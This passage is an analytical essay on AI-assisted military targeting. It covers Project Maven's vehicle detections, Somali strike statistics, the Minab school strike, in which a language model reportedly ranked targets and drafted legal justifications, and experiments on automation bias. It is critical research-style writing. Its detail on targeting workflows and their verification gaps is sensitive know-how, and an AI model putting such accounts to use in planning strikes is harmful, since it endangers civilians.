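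A tool that performs worse than an analyst can still help by finding objects the analyst misses. Suppose the figures measure the share of objects found, so that an analyst misses 16 per cent and Maven misses 40 per cent. If their misses are independent, only 6.4 per cent of objects will escape both. The real share would probably be higher, because darkness or camouflage can hide the same truck from both.

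The software's confidence scores can mislead. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 per cent confidence, according to a general quoted by Military Times. He blamed the data used to train it. A label such as "vehicle, 90%" estimates only how likely the object is to be a vehicle, and an approver should ask how often detections with that score have proved correct in similar terrain and weather.

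### A vehicle in Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving Barakat, a 35-year-old labourer, home from their work at an olive press. Most of the American surveillance was aimed at the compound. According to Shabibi, Maven detected the friends' vehicle, which human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, in a book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson.

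Barakat told the US broadcaster NPR that helicopters arrived and the vehicle was suddenly hit. Both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim. The Pentagon opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.

The detection showed the commander where a vehicle was. This was useful because a car full of fighters could otherwise have reached the troops unseen. But it did not show who was inside, whether they were armed, or whether they knew about the raid.

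Observers who had missed the vehicle had presumably also not seen where it came from. A vehicle that first appears on the screen 300 metres from a raid can look like reinforcements, even if its driver is on the way home from work.

The vehicle's position was only weak evidence about its occupants. Suppose 5 per cent of the vehicles in the area carried fighters, and that fighters were six times as likely as anyone else to drive that close to the raid. The chance that this vehicle carried fighters would then be about 24 per cent. That is a good reason to turn a camera towards it or try to stop it. To justify an attack, the commander needed evidence of what the people inside were doing, which the detection could not provide.

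Barisha would count as a success in a test of Maven's accuracy, because the software correctly detected a vehicle. Better software would have detected more vehicles, but it would not have identified the people in them.

### Somalia before and after Maven

The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Shabibi looked at the totals for one country, Somalia. Maven arrived at Baledogle, a Somali airbase where US special forces were stationed, in December 2017, according to Manson's reporting. The figures below are Airwars' counts for the two years on either side of that date, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a post on a little-known website. The deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

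| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes in which civilians were reportedly killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but that could be chance. If the true numbers were 9 strikes out of 64 and 32 out of 153, random variation would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four.

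The rules also changed. According to The Intercept (2019), Donald Trump began treating parts of Somalia as a war zone in March 2017, so strikes there no longer needed near certainty. This could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each. The looser rules were already in force for about nine months before Maven arrived, so the periods in the table do not match the two sets of rules.

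Maven may have added to the deaths by helping commanders find more people to attack, and it may also have prevented some deaths in strikes that would have happened anyway. To find out, researchers would need to know which strikes used the software and compare them with similar strikes made without it under the same rules. Shabibi accepts that other factors contributed, and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role from what the Pentagon discloses. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), The Intercept's version of the investigation, concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that conclusion, but they are not evidence that Maven made things worse.

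The official count of civilian deaths is little help. Airwars' archived page *US Forces in Somalia* lists five deaths that US forces had confirmed since 2007, while Airwars' own minimum was 91. The newer figures total 104 deaths in only four of those years, so they must use broader criteria or later information.

### One map for everything

Google worked on Maven at first but pulled out in 2018, after more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter of protest. The software company Palantir took over and built the Maven Smart System. It combines more than 150 kinds of data, including drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Manson describes it as "Google Earth for war", a map of white dots, each with details such as what is there and whether it is friend or foe. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*,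 that every US combatant command was using the system by April 2026.

A camera may have recorded the building under one of those dots, but the label "foe" came from a person or a database, perhaps long before the picture was taken.

By 2026 the system also used Anthropic's Claude, a language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text that can summarise and write documents. Reports differ on what Claude did. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Claude scanned and summarised documents, while the Maven Smart System itself could suggest targets and help staff set priorities. According to Military Times, Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for striking them. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the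 first day of the war with Iran.

Ranking targets by importance does not check whether their records are correct, whichever program does the ranking. If an old entry describes a school as a naval base, the school will rank as highly as a real base would. A legal justification based on the same entry could be well argued and still be wrong about the building.

The system makes planning much faster. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, 50 to 100 people spent six months planning about 1,000 targets. In the Iran war, he said, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Sankar was promoting his company's product, but if he was right and that person worked twelve hours a day, they spent about five minutes on each target.

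### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Drones did not fire the missiles, but commanders planning a drone strike can depend on the same records.

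The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Its change of use was visible for years:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | A wall appears between the school and the military compound |
| By 2017 | Builders appear to have finished the walls and separate entrances |
| 2018 | A satellite image shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings |
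| 2019 | An American analyst notices changes and records them in a system that is not connected to the main target database |
| After 2019 | The site remains in the database as a military facility |
| February 2026 | Staff feed the old classification into Maven, and the site becomes a recommended target for the first day |

According to The Decoder, the database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Out-of-date records were already a problem in the mid-2010s, when some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

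The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. Its age does not fully explain the mistake, because an image from about 2019 should already have shown the wall, the entrances and the pitch. Someone needed to compare it with an older image, or check it for signs that the site was no longer military. American reviewers examined the building several times, according to The Decoder, but nobody updated the database.

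US procedure includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether Central Command used it for Minab. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and Project Maven's first director, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

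US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials told the Los Angeles Times that the demand for such a large opening attack had left less time to finalise the targets. But comparing each site with a recent image and searching for it on a public map might take only ten minutes, or about 167 hours for 1,000 targets. Central Command's civilian-harm team once had ten people, who could have done this in less than two ten-hour days. After Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts, it had one, who would have needed almost 17 days. The team did not review the school, partly because commanders had left the team out of the planning.

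### Did AI play any part?

Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. Albergotti argued in March 2026 that AI probably would not have made this error, because an internet search could have revealed the school. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian drone company, also blamed old data when he spoke to Military Times, though he had no inside knowledge of the strike.

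In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told the Los Angeles Times that some staff at Central Command had relied too much on Maven's AI and had expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why the staff expected this. A Palantir spokesperson said that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

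No published evidence shows that software mistook a school for a naval base, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not establish that AI decided to attack the school. People had left the wrong classification in the database. But Maven passed that classification on to the planners and cut hours of work to a few minutes. Some staff thought the system was checking the records. If their colleagues assumed the same, the records may have gone unchecked.

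Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the feature had already caught some anomalies. This supports Albergotti's argument that AI could have prevented the strike, but only if the software has access to the right information. A program that checked only the target database would not flag an out-of-date entry whose details were consistent with each other.

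The Pentagon has not published its investigation. A preliminary internal inquiry found the United States responsible, as NPR confirmed in *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (WBOI, 2026). By October 2026 the full report had been nearly complete for months, but senior officials planned to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times). Nobody outside the government can therefore check the anonymous officials' claims about Maven against the evidence.

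The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found in September that the United States had not taken every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target, a failure it said "went beyond negligence". It also found reasonable grounds to regard the attack as a war crime. A senior US official told the Los Angeles Times that the United States "does not target civilians", but the duty to verify a target applies even when nobody intends to hit a school.

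### The source and age of each item

Old records are dangerous on a long target list even if sites rarely change. If one military site in a thousand becomes civilian each year, a list of 1,000 military sites with ten-year-old records would include about ten that are now civilian. Their entries would look the same as the other 990, and a decision-maker would have no warning that some might be wrong unless the screen showed how old the records were.

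The approver needs both the date of the image or report and the date when someone last compared the classification with new evidence. Reviewers looked at the Minab site several times without correcting its entry, so a "last reviewed" date alone could have made an old classification look current.

The approver also needs to know where each piece of information came from, because pieces that seem to agree may depend on the same assumption, as phone signals and video can. A dot on the map, a language model's summary and a draft legal justification could all come from one database entry.

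How soon an item goes out of date depends on what it describes:

| Item on the screen | Source the approver should see | How soon it can go out of date |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle detected in drone video | The camera, the software and its error rate in similar conditions | Within minutes, if nobody keeps the vehicle in view |
| A building classed as military | The original report and the latest image | Over months or years, or as soon as its use changes |
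| A claim that a phone belongs to the target | The person who last confirmed who uses it | As soon as he lends it or gives it away |
| A language model's summary or ranking | The documents and database entries it used | When any record it depends on goes out of date |

At Minab, the entry could have read: "Naval facility, according to a classification at least seven years old. Latest image from 2019, not compared with a current one." Even without the analyst's missing note, the commander would then have known to ask for a new image before approving the strike.

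## Experiments on how people use machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when the available evidence should lead one to reject it, while algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice that it would be better to follow. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) illustrates aversion with Iran Air Flight 655, which the American warship USS Vincennes shot down in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected this and acted on its own mistaken judgement.

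People can also trust a machine too much by failing to act because it raised no alarm. Some Central Command staff reportedly made this mistake before the Minab strike by expecting Maven to flag out-of-date intelligence. The experiments closest to a drone strike test the simpler question of whether people accept a wrong recommendation.

### A robot that guessed

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments presented to participants as drone warfare. The first involved 135 students, who took part for course credit, and the second involved 423 Americans, who took part online for $4.50 each. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike.

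Each participant then completed 12 rounds:

1. Eight aerial pictures appeared for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians.
2. One picture reappeared without its symbol. The participant said which symbol it had carried, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.
3. A robot agreed or disagreed.
4. The participant answered again and gave a new confidence rating.
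5. The robot repeated its view, and the participant decided whether to fire a missile.

The robot could not process such images, but it told participants that it could, though it might be wrong. It disagreed with them in half the rounds, whether or not they were right, and they did not find out during the task which answers were correct.

| | Students | Online volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
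| Answers kept when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Firing decisions that went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Answers that were right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the rounds where the robot disagreed with participants, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points among the students and 24 among the online volunteers, which Holbrook and colleagues summarise as a loss of about 20 per cent. Participants almost always kept their answers when the robot agreed, so accuracy over all the rounds fell by roughly half as much. In the disputed rounds, the online volunteers did worse than they would have by tossing a coin. Because their first answers were usually right, the robot was usually wrong when it contradicted them.

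People also became about 16 points more confident when the robot agreed with them, although its agreement gave them no information. An approver who heard that a drone operator had become more confident after checking with the software might take the change as further evidence.

In both experiments, people were more likely to reverse an "enemy" answer than a "civilian" one, with odds about 1.6 times as high in the researchers' statistical models. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may resist bad advice to kill more than bad advice to hold fire. That would give bystanders only limited protection. If half the disputed answers in the online experiment were "civilian", volunteers must have reversed at least a third of those, even if they reversed every "enemy" answer.

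It is less clear that these people ignored evidence, as the definition of automation bias requires. The symbol had disappeared, so they could check the robot only against their memory. Those who gave in had started out about 50 per cent confident, and someone who is guessing does better by following an adviser who is right more often than not. The students also could not easily have told from the robot's behaviour that it was unreliable. It disagreed with them in six rounds out of 12, and a robot that was right 90 per cent of the time would have disagreed in about four.

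The experiments show that people can't recognise a useless adviser if they never learn the right answers. A strike team may be in the same position. After many of the strikes in Operation Haymaker, US forces did not know whom they had killed.

The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than a projection of it. In the online experiment, volunteers reversed 68 per cent of the answers disputed by a humanoid robot and 65 per cent of those disputed by a machine that gave its verdicts in a text box. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) likewise found that giving AI advisers a human-like appearance had no systematic effect on how much people relied on them. The plainness of a military display is therefore unlikely to prevent overtrust.

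### Cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all 25 or younger and all of whom had attended university. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden.

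In most rounds, an adviser then offered an identification, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst. They also said either that it had undergone "extensive testing and training" on such aircraft or that it was still being tested and trained. They called these descriptions of testing high and low confidence, but participants saw no probability.

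| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice answers that were right | 77% | 52% |
| Answers changed after advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed when the adviser was still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets changed their answers less often than the public and gave much more weight to how well the adviser had been tested. Neither group cared much whether the adviser was an AI or a person. The paper's summary tables give higher shares of changed answers, 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, with no explanation of the discrepancy. The ratio between the groups is similar in both sets of figures.

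The last two rows cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. The percentages for following wrong advice are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8 per cent of the time and the public 18 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

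The figures for rejecting right advice probably exaggerate aversion. The cadets' percentages are based on 516 rounds, close to the 524 or so expected if the researchers included every easier round with AI advice, even those where the AI agreed with the cadet (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9). The researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. A cadet who answered correctly and kept the answer after the AI agreed would therefore count as rejecting right advice. If cadets' first answers were as accurate as they were during practice, most of the 229 recorded rejections would be of this kind. The finding that both groups were far more prone to aversion than to automation bias is therefore doubtful.

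Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training in AI and decision-making may explain why cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public, but accept that they cannot prove it. The two groups also took the test at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more common. In addition, the public's practice score of 52 per cent was barely better than guessing between two options, and people who are guessing have less reason to stick to their answers.

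When the adviser disagreed with them, both groups changed their answers much less often than Holbrook's participants did. In each study the advice was as likely to be wrong as right, so the adviser should have disagreed in about half the rounds. Even on the higher of Kahn's figures, cadets changed their answers after about 28 per cent of disagreements, and the public after 46 per cent. Many of them could compare the advice with the visible shape of an aircraft, while Holbrook's participants had nothing left to look at. This plausibly explains the difference, but the studies differ in too many ways to prove it.

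### Soldiers who trusted the machine less

The largest military experiment found the opposite of automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports two experiments using a replica of a real targeting system. They involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

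Shereshevsky (2026, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*) found that participants were less willing to approve strikes when the information came from software than when it came from intelligence officers. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

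Approving fewer strikes may be the right decision. If the software has identified the wrong man, an officer who distrusts it saves his life. Extra detail that makes officers more willing to approve a strike helps only if the recommendation is sound. Officers who approved fewer strikes on the software's advice than on human analysts' advice may still have trusted both too much.

The result could be consistent with the 20-second reviews of Lavender's names, although the two seem to conflict. Those officers reportedly did not have to examine the evidence, so an officer could distrust the system and still approve its names. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that commanders are at fault if they write procedures that require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. A test of individual officers would not detect that fault.

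Australian trainee officers paid little attention to a machine's labels, whether right or wrong. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), 81 trainees played a gunner protecting colleagues from 500 metres away. They could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Each watched 12 video clips in which a stranger produced a weapon, a camera or a phone. Some clips had a correct label, some a wrong one and some none. The labels looked like those from software that identifies objects on a screen.

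The labels had no significant effect on whether participants made the right decision. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need a label, so they darkened and blurred it for a second group, but the result was the same. That group had only 27 people, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The labels did not mislead the trainees, but they did not prevent a serious error either. When a stranger in military clothing was wrongly labelled in the clearer footage, the researchers estimate that trainees would decide correctly 94 per cent of the time if he held a rifle, but only 32 per cent of the time if he held a camera. They would usually have shot the man with the camera. The researchers blame the camera's unusual shape. A correct label should have helped, but they found no difference between correct and wrong labels in those clips.

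### Showing how sure the machine is

The confidence scores that software displays can affect how sure people are of their own judgement. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 on a seven-point scale when an AI's certainty was high, and about 5.6 when it was low. They were also more confident when the AI was right than when it was wrong, but that difference was about half as large.

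This does no harm if the machine's high-confidence answers are usually right. But the experimental US Air Force targeting system was far less accurate than its confidence scores suggested. If its operators had reacted like these participants, they would have become more confident in answers that were mostly wrong.

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people may reject a machine's confident accusation even when it is correct. Calling a man a militant is also an accusation, and Holbrook's participants were similarly reluctant to change an identification from civilian to enemy. A high confidence score might therefore sway a crew less when it counts against a person than when it clears him, though nobody has tested this with real targeting software.

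The evidence favours telling people how an adviser performed in tests over showing them only how certain it is. The cadets changed almost twice as many answers when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, which was sensible given what they had heard. But the advice was no more accurate in those cases, so a false claim of testing would have persuaded them just as well. A display should therefore give a measured error rate instead of a general assurance. The cadet experiment did not test whether officers would use that rate correctly.

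### When explanations increase misplaced trust

In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) found that explanations meant to help people notice a machine's errors can make them less likely to do so. They asked 57 people with some experience of AI to check 20 alerts from software that detects cyber-attacks on drone networks. The software was right about 14 and wrong about six.

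A third of the participants saw only the software's verdicts. Another third could consult a dashboard of charts explaining each verdict, and the rest could question a chatbot that drew on the same evidence. All of them answered once before using the material they were given and again afterward.

| | No explanation | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
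| Made the right decision | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Switched to the software's answer when they were wrong and it was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when they were right and it was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Explanations improved accuracy overall, but they also made people much more likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong one. This happened most often with the chatbot. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that its fluent answers made the advice easier to accept without checking the underlying data.

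Someone who accepted all the software's verdicts would have been right about 14 of the 20 alerts, or 70 per cent. People who were given explanations did hardly any better than that, so most of their improvement could have come from agreeing with the software more often. If the software had been wrong about most of the alerts, agreeing more often would have lowered their scores.

Other experiments found that explanations did little to help people tell good advice from bad. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a test in which people answered a question, saw an AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37 to 50 per cent when they saw the AI's answer. The explanation made them more confident, but their accuracy was then 49 per cent. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), people making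 parole decisions agreed with the AI 59 per cent of the time without explanations and 57 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

An explanation is more likely to help if it shows people something they can check for themselves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti that found that the best designs for reducing automation bias encourage people to verify the machine's output independently.

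HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper from a German defence company and a research institute, describes such a design. When software monitoring the sea cannot classify a boat as military or civilian, it prompts the officer for help and highlights the parts of the image behind each possible label. The officer can see that the military label is based on a harpoon, and that the boat is a fishing boat. A chatbot might describe the harpoon as "a possible weapon mounted on the bow", which sounds like a reason to accept the military label. The white paper only proposes this display, so it does not show whether officers would catch more errors with it.

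### Deciding before seeing the advice

Having people answer before the machine does is not enough by itself to protect their judgement. Holbrook's participants answered first and still reversed most of the answers that the robot disputed. Answering first may still help, but neither Holbrook's study nor Kahn's can show how much, because every participant in both answered before seeing the advice.

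In an experiment on planning healthy meals, Buçinca and colleagues reduced overtrust by making people think before they accepted a machine's advice. Citing this experiment, Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring people to deliberate before the machine gives its recommendation, or showing the recommendation only if they ask for it. Choosing a meal is very different from identifying a target, so a military would need to test both ideas on its own staff.

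Answering first could also make people too attached to their own view. In the experiment with staged answers, the researchers told participants that the AI had been right about 76 per cent of the time, but participants were right only 50 per cent of the time after seeing its answer. If the AI was that accurate on these questions, they would have done much better by always following it.

A stronger reason to record the person's first answer is that it shows whether the person and the machine agreed independently. In Holbrook's experiments, people's second answers matched the robot's in about 79 per cent of rounds among the students and 83 per cent among the volunteers. An approver who saw only those answers would think that two assessors had usually reached the same conclusion. But the first answers matched the robot's only half the time, as expected if one of the two was guessing.

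Before a strike, a screener might report a child, see that the software has detected only adults, and withdraw the report. If the team keeps a record of the first report, the approver can see that the screener changed his mind after seeing the software's result, and can ask whether he also saw something new in the video.

### From volunteers to a strike team

None of these experiments tested a working drone crew or strike cell, and no public experiment appears to have done so. Shereshevsky's participants were military personnel, but the published summaries do not describe them as targeting staff. Of the 81 Australian trainees, ten had operated a remote weapon and four had combat experience. Researchers often use students even when studying military technology. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* tested how 193 students and members of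 the public used automated advice to choose uncrewed vehicles.

Professionals may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that evidence of the bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks that matched their real work. Many of the studies that found a strong bias used online workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. A drone crew, by contrast, knows what a weapon looks like on screen and would have to live with a mistake.

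But strike teams face pressures that these volunteers did not. They may be tired, short of time or afraid of another bombing, and so more prone to confirmation bias. A commander may want more targets. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A crew that has seen the software get hundreds of detections right may stop checking its results and miss a fatal mistake.

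The experiments are therefore better evidence of the mistakes people can make, such as growing surer because a worthless adviser agrees with them, than of how people would perform in a real operation. They do not establish that a drone crew would reverse 58 or 67 per cent of disputed identifications, or that trained officers would accept only 8 per cent of wrong advice. An armed force that relies on its staff to catch the software's errors should have to demonstrate that they can do so.

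### What remains untested

Rare errors are difficult to study. Nguyen's software was wrong about 30 per cent of the alerts, which gave participants many chances to catch errors. To estimate within ten percentage points how often crews accept wrong advice, researchers would need about 96 wrong recommendations. If a targeting system is wrong 5 per cent of the time, they would need about 1,900 recommendations in total to get that many.

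Most of the experiments also lasted a single session. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, reviewed 104 experiments on people working with AI and called for more studies that follow teams over time and in normal working conditions. They did not formally grade the experiments' quality, so the number of experiments does not show how strong the evidence is. Kahn and colleagues suggest experiments on teams, which could test what happens when an armed force's own procedures encourage too much trust in an algorithm. They note that their own test could not detect mistakes people make because a system raised no alarm, the kind reportedly made at Minab.

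A military could study all of this without risking anyone's life. It could show serving crews recorded drone video, insert wrong labels and out-of-date records, and count how many of these errors the crews catch with different displays. Some crews should give their answer before seeing the software's, and others after. The recordings should include strikes that killed the wrong people, provided the crews do not know which ones those are.
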